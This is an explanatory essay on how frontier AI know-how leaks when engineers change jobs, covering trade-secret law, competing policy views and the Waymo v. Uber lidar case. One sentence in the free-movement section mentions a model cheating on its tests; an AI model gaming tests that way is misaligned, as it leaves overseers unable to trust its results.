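# Departing Engineers and the Leakage of Frontier AI Capabilities

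## What an engineer can take to a new job

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and only a few companies can build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading developers in China include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies compete for a limited number of engineers, who change employers or leave to found their own companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has done both. Mike Froman, introducing him at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, said Amodei had worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research. At the end of 2020, Amodei and a group of colleagues left and started Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

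Engineers who change jobs take knowledge with them. The law lets them use much of it but forbids them to use some, and the boundary is often unclear. Governments also have an interest, because frontier AI has military uses and a rival state could benefit from what an engineer knows.

### Weights, files and memory

A departing engineer could take model weights, documents and code, or knowledge in their head. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Documents and code include training software, configuration files, design notes and experimental results. An engineer could write down some of the knowledge in their head if asked, such as a setting or a diagram. The rest is tacit knowledge, which the engineer can use but has not written down and perhaps cannot, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong.

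These things differ enormously in size. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one of the learned numbers) and store each in two bytes, a common format. The file then fills 10¹² × 2 bytes, or about two terabytes. A ten-page training recipe, which sets out what data to use and with what settings, has roughly 3,000 characters to the page. At one byte per character that is 30,000 bytes, or 30 kilobytes. Dividing the one by the other gives

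2 × 10¹² ÷ 3 × 10⁴ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷,

so the recipe is some 67 million times smaller. Compressing the weights changes little: at half a byte per parameter the file still fills half a terabyte, about 17 million times the size of the recipe. A full training codebase is larger than a recipe, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters come to only two megabytes, a millionth of the weights.

A model's weights are easier to guard because the file is so large. The model runs on servers and hardly anyone needs their own copy, so a laboratory can keep the file on a few machines and limit how much data may leave them. Under a limit of ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to move two terabytes, which would give security staff time to notice. The recipe is small enough to send almost instantly under the same limit. An engineer could also take it without using a network, because a person can memorize the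 important parts of ten pages but not a trillion weights. Size is not a complete defense, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the laboratory still has to control its servers and their ports. The recipe is harder to lock away, though, because people need it where they work.

### Kinds of algorithmic insight

A recipe is valuable for its algorithmic insights, which are techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether written down or only remembered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, sorts these insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. All the examples below are public now, but each was once known only to the people who had worked it out.

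Pretraining is the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of it. It takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a laboratory with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla after their model, is about twenty tokens per parameter. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, that means about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. A laboratory that knew this one number before its competitors could have trained a better model for the same money.

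Post-training is the further training developers give a model after pretraining, usually at far lower cost. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the second one. The adjusted model follows instructions much more reliably, without another round of pretraining.

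Inference is running a finished model, and insights at this stage make it faster, cheaper or better. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model drafts the next several tokens and the large model checks the draft all at once, keeping the tokens it accepts. Because checking the draft takes less time than producing the tokens one by one, users get their answers sooner.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run or adapt the model at once, without doing any research. A leaked insight instead gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", meaning that its holder can apply it to one generation of models after another. In their example, someone who had learned the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have greatly improved any language model they were able to train. Without enough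 computing power, data and skilled people to train a model, however, the holder of a training recipe can do little except sell it or pass it on. A thief can also learn some of the methods behind a model by studying its stolen weights closely.

At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei described compact insights of this kind as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The figure is one executive's round number, with no calculation behind it, and he gave it while asking for government help against industrial espionage. His description of the secrets' size fits the examples above.

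### The legal terms

Under US federal law, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or engineering information, "whether tangible or intangible" (chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code, as reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

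Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret that one knows, or has reason to know, was obtained by improper means such as theft or bribery. It also covers disclosing or using a secret without consent and in breach of a duty to protect it. A competitor does not misappropriate a secret by developing the same method independently or by taking apart a lawfully bought product to work it out.

Workers may lawfully use general skill and experience from one job in the next, though no statute lists what this includes. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Economy* notes that courts are wary of employers who try to claim such skill and experience as a trade secret. The law firm Procopio advises companies to tell new hires to rely on their general skill and experience and leave a former employer's confidential information behind.

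A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which a worker promises not to reveal or use certain confidential information, usually both during and after the job. It does not restrict where the worker may work next. It also helps the employer show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

A noncompete bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. To enforce it, the employer has to show that the worker made such a move, but not that the worker passed on any secrets. California, home to many AI companies, voids nearly all such terms in employment contracts (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

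During garden leave, an employer keeps paying a departing worker, who does no work and may not start a job elsewhere. The worker's knowledge goes out of date in the meantime.

### One engineer, four things to carry

Suppose an engineer, Ruth, resigns after four years on a frontier laboratory's pretraining team to join a competitor. She takes a copy of a code repository, a hyperparameter schedule she remembers, knowledge of which experiments failed, and better judgment than she had when she started.

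The repository is the easy case. Parts of it may be open-source software that anyone can download, but the laboratory's own training code is a trade secret if the laboratory has guarded it with reasonable care. Ruth can be liable without using the code, because knowingly acquiring a secret by improper means is misappropriation. The criminal provisions in WIPO's text also cover unauthorized copying, downloading and uploading with the required intent. Copying can be traced, since the laboratory's systems can log the transfer and an investigator can compare files on Ruth's new computer with the originals.

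Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. A schedule specifies how they change during the run. Ruth might remember that the rate climbs to a certain peak over the first 2,000 steps and then falls along a curve to a tenth of it. The schedule fits in one sentence, so she can remember it without copying anything. *Noncompetes, NDAs And AI-Enhanced Job Hopping* (2025), from the law blog Terms.Law, finds three positions on memorized information in older court decisions. Some judges treated deliberate memorization as no better than copying. Others let employees use what they had learned, even in a secret environment. A middle group protected detailed and specific information, such as an exact formula or configuration file, whether the employee had written it down or memorized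 it. Ruth's schedule looks like something that group would protect, and the federal definition of a trade secret, which includes intangible information, also supports protecting it.

It is hard to detect that an engineer has reused her old laboratory's training settings. Nobody outside the new employer can normally see its settings, and the finished model may show no obvious sign of them. If the old laboratory sued and obtained the new employer's configuration files, matching numbers would be some evidence of copying but not proof, because competent engineers who tune similar models can arrive at similar values.

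Ruth's knowledge of failed experiments can be worth as much as the schedule. Say her team tried 40 changes to its training method, at $500,000 of computing time each, and four helped. A competitor that would otherwise have tried the other 36 saves $18 million if she steers it away from them. This knowledge can also be a trade secret. The official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the US states, say that the definition covers long and costly research showing that a process is a dead end, because a competitor could profit greatly from knowing the result. They cite a 1975 decision in a dispute between Telex and IBM, in which the court imposed liability for development costs saved on a product that never reached the market.

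But Ruth would use this knowledge by not repeating experiments that failed, which leaves no files. A meeting note might show her advising against an idea, but more likely she would just suggest something else. It is also hard to say what the law could reasonably require of her. She cannot forget the failures, and an employer that made her repeat them to prove her honesty would be wasting money.

Ruth can take her judgment with her to a new job. She can tell from the first hours of a training run that it will go wrong, or see that a result is too good to be true. This is general skill and experience, so using it is not unlawful, and a federal court may not place conditions on her new job merely because of what she knows. Yet her judgment came largely from the failed experiments. "Method X diverged at this size with these settings" is a research result her old employer may own, while "I would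 be careful with methods like X" is an opinion. Ruth may not know at what point between the two she stops revealing a secret and is only using her skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that former employees often may not recognize that something they know is proprietary.

### A rival company or a rival state

Ruth's new employer matters as much as what she takes with her. If it is another American laboratory with comparable safeguards, her old employer may lose money and part of its lead, but the capability stays among companies that already had something close to it, under the same courts and government. The dispute between xAI and OpenAI was a commercial rivalry of this kind. xAI alleged that OpenAI had obtained its secrets through departing engineers, and on June 15, 2026 a federal court in San Francisco dismissed the trade-secret claims with prejudice, which bars xAI from filing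 them again. *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (IPWatchdog, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin declined to treat questions about a candidate's past work as a request for secrets.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous or strategically important capability to more actors, above all to rival states and to actors with weaker safeguards. Ruth would contribute to it if she took her schedule to a laboratory that works for a rival state's military, or to a group that would release a dangerous model without testing it. A damages award years later could not take the capability back. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

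Federal criminal law draws a similar line in a slightly different place. Theft of a trade secret for commercial benefit carries up to 10 years in prison. If the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an entity or agent acting for one, the crime is economic espionage and the maximum is 15 years. The charge depends on who benefits, not on how dangerous the capability is. A thief who helped an allied government's research institute would face a heavier charge than one who sold the same files to a reckless private company at home.

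An engineer's move to a domestic competitor can be ordinary commercial rivalry at the time and still expose what she knows to a rival state later. Suppose Ruth joins a domestic start-up with poor security. A year later, a foreign intelligence service breaks into its network and finds a configuration file containing the training schedule she brought from her old job.

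## Three views of the risk

People disagree about how much harm moves like Ruth's do and how to respond. On the containment view, staff knowledge is one of the main ways AI capabilities spread, which justifies limits on what engineers may see and where they may work next. On the free-movement view, the law should protect secret information but leave engineers free to change jobs. On the limited-value view, leaked know-how gives little lasting advantage because it soon goes out of date and using it takes computing power and a team. A person can consistently hold parts of several views, for instance by supporting free movement between American laboratories but strict limits on moves to a rival state's laboratories.

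### The containment view

The case for containment starts from how much better algorithms are worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year that is a gain of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

or roughly threefold. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer whose algorithms are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power to get the same result (2.8 × 2.8 ≈ 8). Giving that developer the missing two years of progress would help it as much as giving it eight times the chips.

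The next premise is that this progress is hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by its size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life. Ruth's hyperparameter schedule shows what each means:

- **Size** is how much information the insight contains. The schedule is tiny, whereas a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines has to leave as a file.
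- **Access** is how many people need the insight for their work. Everyone who launches a training run needs the schedule, and any of them could leak it.
- **Medium** is where the insight exists. The schedule is in a configuration file, probably in some slides, and in the team's memory. Locking the file does nothing about the rest.
- **Observability** is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Nobody could read the schedule off the model's answers. But anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could see the general idea.
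- **Transferability** is how well the insight works on other models and hardware. Ruth's exact numbers may suit only models like the one her team trained, while a rule for choosing the numbers at any scale would be worth far more.
- **Shelf life** is how long the insight gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it.

An insight's value has little bearing on how easily a laboratory can defend it. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most current language models, is compact enough to give away in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights to be in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model, because an insight can improve one model after another, a benefit they call a generative advantage.

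Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including six additions to an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. One of the six is "risks from former employees". People who have left may share what they know to advance their careers, out of conviction, because they are bribed or extorted, or by accident. The experts consulted for the study rated this route feasible even for the weakest class of adversary, which is roughly one person with limited security expertise, a few days, a budget of up to $1,000 and no existing access to the laboratory. The rating is plausible, since a former employee already has the information and asking for it takes no hacking skill.

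The rating has less evidence behind it than the long list of attacks might suggest. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by sending in answers. They rated each attack as feasible or not for each class of adversary, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from one to five. If all 20 experts agreed that a weak adversary could learn something from a former employee, the score would be the same whether they thought it would work one time in ten or nine times in ten, and whether they thought the adversary would get a trivial detail or the core of a training recipe.

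The group was also mostly security specialists, and the study's table of expertise lists only one person under AI research. Security specialists are good judges of whether someone could get a former employee to talk, but AI researchers are better placed to judge whether a competitor could use the information. Readers cannot check the individual ratings because the appendix cited for the full scores is about something else.

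Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights deserve protection. They do not estimate the damage from leaks, and they say people disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread. Other writers draw the policy conclusion.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it made no sense for the United States to sacrifice so much for export controls on chips while letting out algorithmic secrets worth as much. He estimated that algorithms were becoming about three times more efficient each year. Because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, he expected the United States to build up a lead worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power, which is two to four years of progress at his estimated rate. By comparison,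 he guessed that the export controls had tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs.

Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million. He still believed the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough. Laboratories could vet those people, monitor them closely and divide information among them. In the long run he wanted researchers to have security clearances, work in government-standard secure facilities and accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He conceded that this would slow research. A single laboratory that accepted a 10% slowdown might lose to its competitors, but if all of them accepted it, the country would keep its lead and most of its speed.

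His figure of 10 to 100 times covers everything the leading laboratories might learn over several years, which is more than any single engineer knows. He also predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Chinese developers have followed closely behind American ones, but departing engineers are only one possible reason.

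Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, described several ways Chinese companies could advance without anyone changing jobs in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said Chinese engineers are innovative in their own right, and their companies also train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million such exchanges to three Chinese companies. Hackers could also break in, as one did at OpenAI in 2023, taking details of how the company develops its technology. But Toner agreed with the containment view on one central point: algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, and researchers frequently carry them between companies and countries in their heads.

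Others favor containment for a different reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and that a race for American dominance is unacceptably dangerous. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of superhuman AI. A halt enforced by controlling chips would weaken if better algorithms let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, so they suggest that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of some algorithmic secrets. They also ask whether governments could steer key experts away from dangerous work, as they did with former Soviet nuclear scientists. They mostly pose these as research questions and have not worked out a program for controlling where engineers go.

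### The free-movement view

California bans noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" they are, in the words of the statute that Chambers quotes. Defenders of free movement think the ban helps explain why so many technology companies grew up there.

AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, wrote the classic comparison, *Regional Advantage* (1994). She asked why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston, when both had been leading centers of electronics in the 1970s. The large computer makers near Boston kept their work in-house and expected loyalty. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed employers often, discussed technical problems with people at other companies, and left to start their own. When the market turned from minicomputers to workstations and personal computers, Silicon Valley could regroup its people and ideas faster.

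Saxenian gave much of the credit to culture. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that the law had helped to create that culture. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, under a rule dating from 1872, long before there was an electronics industry to protect. Gilson saw a collective problem that companies could not easily solve alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company loses $1 million when an engineer leaves for a competitor and gains $2 million when it hires one, because the newcomer's knowledge combines with what its own staff know. If every company loses one engineer and hires one, each comes out $1 million ahead. A company that locks in its own engineers and still hires from others gains $2 million, so each has a reason to use noncompetes. But if they all do, no engineers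 move and every company misses out on the $1 million gain. A law that voids noncompetes for everyone prevents this.

The result depends on the numbers. If a departure cost $3 million, free movement would leave every company worse off, and companies might spend less on research they could not keep to themselves. Gilson recognized this trade-off. He also thought that trade-secret law did little to stop knowledge from spreading in California, because an employer could seldom prove what a former engineer had used. This is a problem for anyone who defends free movement by saying that trade-secret law will protect the secrets, because on Gilson's account some of the benefit comes from knowledge that the law fails to protect.

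Orly Lobel, another law professor, argued in *Talent Wants to Be Free* (2013) that people who can take their skills elsewhere have more reason to improve them. An employer who cannot keep people by contract has to compete for them with pay, interesting work and good treatment. Former employees who remain on good terms can become customers, partners or sources of new recruits.

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer while he was at Google. He later left to co-found a start-up, Character.AI, and Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Someone who favors free movement would see a working labor market, in which a researcher could start a company and a large employer had to pay for his return. Someone who favors containment would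 notice how much he had learned at Google that could now help a competitor.

The legal argument is about fairness as well as growth, since a noncompete binds even an engineer who would have revealed nothing. In Ruth's case, a one-year noncompete would protect one short schedule, but it would also prevent every competitor from benefiting from her judgment, which she may lawfully use. The law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman have argued that even confidentiality agreements act like noncompetes when they cover information that is not really secret, because workers become afraid to use ordinary skills.

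Safety knowledge also spreads when staff move. An engineer who has seen a model cheat on its tests can warn her new colleagues and show them how she caught it. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind, then worked on safety at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. The method was public by then, so he mainly brought experience of making it work. If a noncompete had barred him from working, a laboratory trying to make its models safer would have had to wait for that experience.

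It is unclear how much safety gains when engineers change companies, and companies can also share safety information by publishing it. Toner listed the information that governments and the public most need from AI companies, including test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue and employees' reports of danger. Little of it overlaps with trade secrets, so companies could disclose most of it without helping competitors much. Practical safety skills are harder to write down, and they are hard to separate from capabilities. Learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful. A rule that kept engineers from taking capability secrets to a competitor could easily keep them from taking some safety skills too.

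The main weakness of the free-movement view when applied to frontier AI is that Saxenian and Gilson studied commercial companies in the same country. Knowledge that one Silicon Valley company lost usually helped another nearby. Their work does not show that the same openness is good when the recipient works for a rival state's military. Defenders can make an exception for such employers, which for many of them would be a small concession. That exception would not cover a case like Ruth's. She moved to a domestic start-up, and a foreign intelligence service then stole her schedule from it.

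### The limited-value view

Someone who learns a secret still has to use it before it goes out of date, a premise that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also accept. An insight can lose its value because another developer finds it independently or a better method replaces it, and they note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks.

The recipient also needs computing power. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts the United States' AI computing capacity at about ten times China's. Take an American laboratory with one unit of computing power and the best algorithms, and a Chinese one with a tenth of a unit and algorithms a year behind, so a third as efficient. The Chinese laboratory's effective compute is

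1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30

of the American one's. If an engineer brings it the entire missing year, its algorithms catch up and its effective compute rises to 1/10. It is still ten times behind. A supporter of containment would reply that one hire had tripled the laboratory's effective compute, when a government might spend years on export controls to prevent a threefold gain. They are using the same numbers and disagree about what matters. The limited-value view is strongest if the danger lies in losing the lead. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, tripling a rival's effective compute brings that day closer even though the rival is still behind.

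Some insights don't require a huge computing budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training and inference techniques can be cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to use on a model whose weights are public. Ruth's pretraining schedule would be useless to such a team, but a colleague who knew a new way to get better answers from a finished model could help it immediately.

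Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes research programs as depending on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together for long periods. If that is right, a departing engineer takes only part of what made the old laboratory successful. Ruth may know the learning-rate schedule but not how one colleague cleaned the training text or how another kept thousands of chips working together for months. Companies can get around this by hiring several members of a team, as Google did when it brought back Shazeer, but a whole team costs more and is harder to recruit without anyone noticing.

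The last step in the argument is that the knowledge will spread anyway. Abiri cites a ranking based on users' preferences in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes this partly to falling costs and partly to developers releasing models openly, as they did with about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023. He also points to researchers who change jobs. He argues that nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect particular facts but do not stop people from taking tacit expertise, methods and general insights with them.

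Abiri argues that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead that will not last, so he did not need to measure how much of the spread came from departing engineers. If Chinese laboratories caught up mainly through published research and their own ideas, keeping American engineers at home would have changed little, but if they did so mainly by hiring people who knew American methods, the same figures would support containment. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China, but that figure does not measure what they later took from one employer to another.

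The figures also measure only how close the finished models were. On one widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the two countries fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were scoring near the maximum, which left little room for any of them to lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek's methods saved it a great deal of money, but it still needed hardware to discover and apply them, so its low reported training cost doesn't show that know-how can replace hardware. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a sum that left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

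### Four questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The table gives the answer that each view needs in order to support its conclusion.

| Question | Containment | Free movement | Limited value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the value leave in files or in heads? | Much of it leaves in heads | Secrets worth suing over are mostly in files; heads hold mostly general skill | Some leaves in heads, but each person has only a part |
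| Can the recipient use it, and for how long? | Yes, for several generations of models | Yes, and the industry as a whole gains | Only with enough computing power and a team, and not for long |
| Do limits on movement slow it, and at what cost? | Yes, and the cost is worth paying | They slow useful knowledge too, and the cost is too high | Not by much, because knowledge spreads in other ways |
| Can internal controls stop it? | Only if they limit what each person learns | They can protect files without restricting jobs | They may buy a little time |

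Which remedies could work depends on whether valuable knowledge leaves in files or in engineers' memories. If nearly all of it left in files, laboratories could log downloads and block transfers, courts could punish the people who copied the files, and there would be little reason to restrict where anyone worked. If an engineer could recreate the important parts from memory, logging her downloads would not help. The laboratory would have to limit what she learned, or someone would have to limit where she worked next.

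How much effort this risk deserves depends on whether the recipient can use the knowledge, and for how long. A frontier competitor has the chips and staff to use Ruth's schedule immediately, but it may already have a similar one. A weaker laboratory has more to learn but fewer chips and staff to apply it. The worst case is a recipient that has plenty of computing power and good engineers but is missing a few important ideas. A well-funded national program could be in that position.

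A study of commercial noncompetes can show how much they reduce pay, company formation and invention, and whether they slow the spread of ideas. It cannot easily show whether a noncompete would stop someone from taking a secret abroad, where an American court may be unable to enforce the agreement. A limit on engineers' movement would burden everyone it covers, though only a few might ever have leaked anything.

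Internal controls can protect secrets while still letting people leave. The main one is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their work requires. If Ruth had known the schedule but not the data recipe or the results of the failed experiments, she could have gone anywhere and taken less with her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of their five security levels. But it also makes research harder, because researchers often solve problems by combining ideas from different teams. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a leading state would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. A laboratory could therefore let its staff leave freely and still lose some of the exchange of ideas that makes free movement valuable.

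### Why court cases mislead

Trade-secret cases are a biased sample for studying whether departing engineers take knowledge in files or in their heads. They provide names, dates and sworn evidence, but someone has to notice a leak before it can reach a court, and copied files are much easier to notice than remembered ideas.

Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, explains how an employer can prepare a case. It advises companies to recover devices, check security logs and get a sworn statement when an employee leaves. If something looks wrong, they should preserve the logs and call in forensic experts. This is good advice for finding a copied repository, but these steps would not show that an engineer had remembered a learning rate.

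A made-up example shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose 1,000 engineers change jobs and 200 of them leak something valuable. Fifty take files and 150 use only what they remember. If 40% of the file cases reach a court but only 2% of the memory cases do, the courts will see

50 × 0.40 = 20 file cases and 150 × 0.02 = 3 memory cases.

A researcher who read all 23 would conclude that 87% of leaks involved files, when the true share was 25%. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the distortion smaller or larger. Because nobody observes the silent leaks, there is no simple way to correct for the distortion.

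Even people who copy files can escape notice for a while. In January 2026, a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing AI secrets. He had pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which the indictment said helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thought Ding was caught only because he then drew attention to himself through start-ups in China. If so, a more careful person who took the same files might never have appeared in court records.

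Court filings can also make leaks look more common than they are. A company may sue to slow a competitor or to scare its own staff out of leaving, and its complaint contains only what it alleges. Chambers suggests that employers who can no longer rely on contracts to keep people may bring more trade-secret claims instead. Lawsuits could therefore increase after a change in contract law even if engineers were taking no more than before.

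Court cases can still show how a leak happens, what the recipient wanted and what a court will accept as proof. A case that ends in a verdict is more informative than a complaint, and internal messages disclosed during a case can show whether the new employer used what it got. But a shortage of cases about knowledge carried in memory is weak evidence that little leaks that way. Better evidence has to come from research that starts with people who changed jobs, whether or not anyone sued them, and looks at what their new employers could do afterwards.

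## Evidence from self-driving cars

Before large language models, the most expensive race in AI was to build a self-driving car. A few companies, most of them with offices in California, hired from the same small pool of specialists and sometimes sued when those specialists moved. The cases produced sworn testimony, forensic reports and internal emails. For each case, we can ask what the engineer took, whether it was in files or in memory, whether the new employer used it, and whether doing so sped up the new employer's progress.

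### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and Anthony Levandowski was one of its leading engineers. By 2016 both Waymo and Uber wanted to design their own lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Judge William Alsup described Levandowski's move from Waymo to Uber when he granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. His findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017) are provisional because they relied on evidence gathered in a hurry, but Uber disputed few of the basic facts.

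In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Waymo's lidar. On December 11 he installed software to open Waymo's store of confidential designs and downloaded more than 14,000 files to a laptop, 9.7 gigabytes in total, including 2 gigabytes from lidar folders. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January he exported six more documents and told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company.

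He formed that company, Ottomotto (usually called Otto), on January 15, 2016, and resigned from Waymo without notice 12 days later. Uber executives were already drawing up a list of what he would have to deliver. By March, Uber had hired a forensics firm to examine his files and devices, and in April the two sides signed an agreement to defend themselves jointly. In August, Uber bought Otto for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving program.

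A string of departures to Otto made Waymo suspicious, and in about October 2016 it found the downloads, ten months after they happened. It still had no evidence that Uber was using the files. In December, a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email containing drawings of an Otto circuit board that Waymo thought looked very like its own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

The limit of ten gigabytes a day would delay a thief of model weights by 200 days, but it would not have stopped Levandowski, because his whole download from the design store would have fit within one day's allowance.

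### What the judge would protect

Waymo listed 121 trade secrets. Alsup thought many were too broad, because Waymo had described whole families of solutions to common engineering problems when it had invented only one solution to each.

One of the disputed secrets concerned where to put laser diodes, the tiny lasers in a lidar, on a circuit board. A diode can stick out past the edge of the board, sit back from the edge or line up with it. Waymo first claimed one of these placements in general as a secret. Alsup found that not credible, since there are only three possibilities and engineers know the advantages of each. Waymo then narrowed its claim to one exact specification, which is redacted in the public version of the order, and said it had taken months of trial and error to find. Alsup thought this would probably qualify as a secret. Uber's lidar, called Fuji, had the same specification.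 An Uber engineer testified that the choice had never mattered much and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not believe him. Fuji also shared an arrangement of boards and diodes with Waymo's device, and Uber could not point to any publication or other lidar that had it.

Another claim covered the spacing between lasers on a board. Alsup called this "Optics 101". A lens forms an image whose size is roughly

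focal length × size of object ÷ distance.

A lens with a focal length of 10 centimeters forms an image one centimeter high of a three-meter pole 30 meters away, and half a centimeter high if the pole is 60 meters away. Light follows the same path in reverse, so two lasers aimed through the lens at the top and bottom of the pole must sit one centimeter apart at 30 meters and half a centimeter apart at 60 meters. Anyone who knows the formula can work out that lasers aimed at distant parts of the road should be closer together. Alsup held that such principles belong to "the intellectual equipment of technical employees" and that no company can own them.

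The same distinction would apply to Ruth. Her exact learning-rate schedule is like the diode specification, while the general knowledge that a learning rate should rise and then fall is like the optics.

Waymo also misjudged some of what Uber was doing. Waymo's expert relied on the supplier's drawings and a document Otto had filed with Nevada regulators to predict under oath that Uber's lidar sent and received light through a single lens, a design Waymo had patented. Waymo's side later inspected Fuji and found that it did not use that design, and Alsup refused any relief on the patents.

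### Injunction, settlement and prison sentence

Alsup concluded that at least some information from the files had probably "seeped into" Uber's lidar work. But he did not ban Uber from using even the two design features that matched, because the harm to its whole lidar program would have been out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far. He ordered Uber to take Levandowski off lidar, do everything in its power to get the files back, and account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. The restriction on Levandowski's work rested on the files he had kept, not merely on what he knew.

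Uber argued mainly that searches of its servers had found none of the 14,000 files. Alsup gave this little weight, since Levandowski could have read them on his own device and told colleagues what to build. He wrote that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable", because Uber could attribute any breakthrough to independent work or to Levandowski's brilliance. The defense had already praised Levandowski in court as "not someone who has to steal anything". Levandowski refused to answer most questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him at the end of May 2017 for not cooperating.

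Alsup pressed Waymo to choose a much shorter list of trade secrets for the jury. FreightWaves' *Uber reaches settlement with Waymo in trade secrets trial* reports that Waymo argued eight at trial, which is under 7% of the original 121. The other 113 may still have had value, since a jury can follow only so many technical disputes, but the reduction shows that the number of secrets in a complaint is a poor guide to how much a company has lost.

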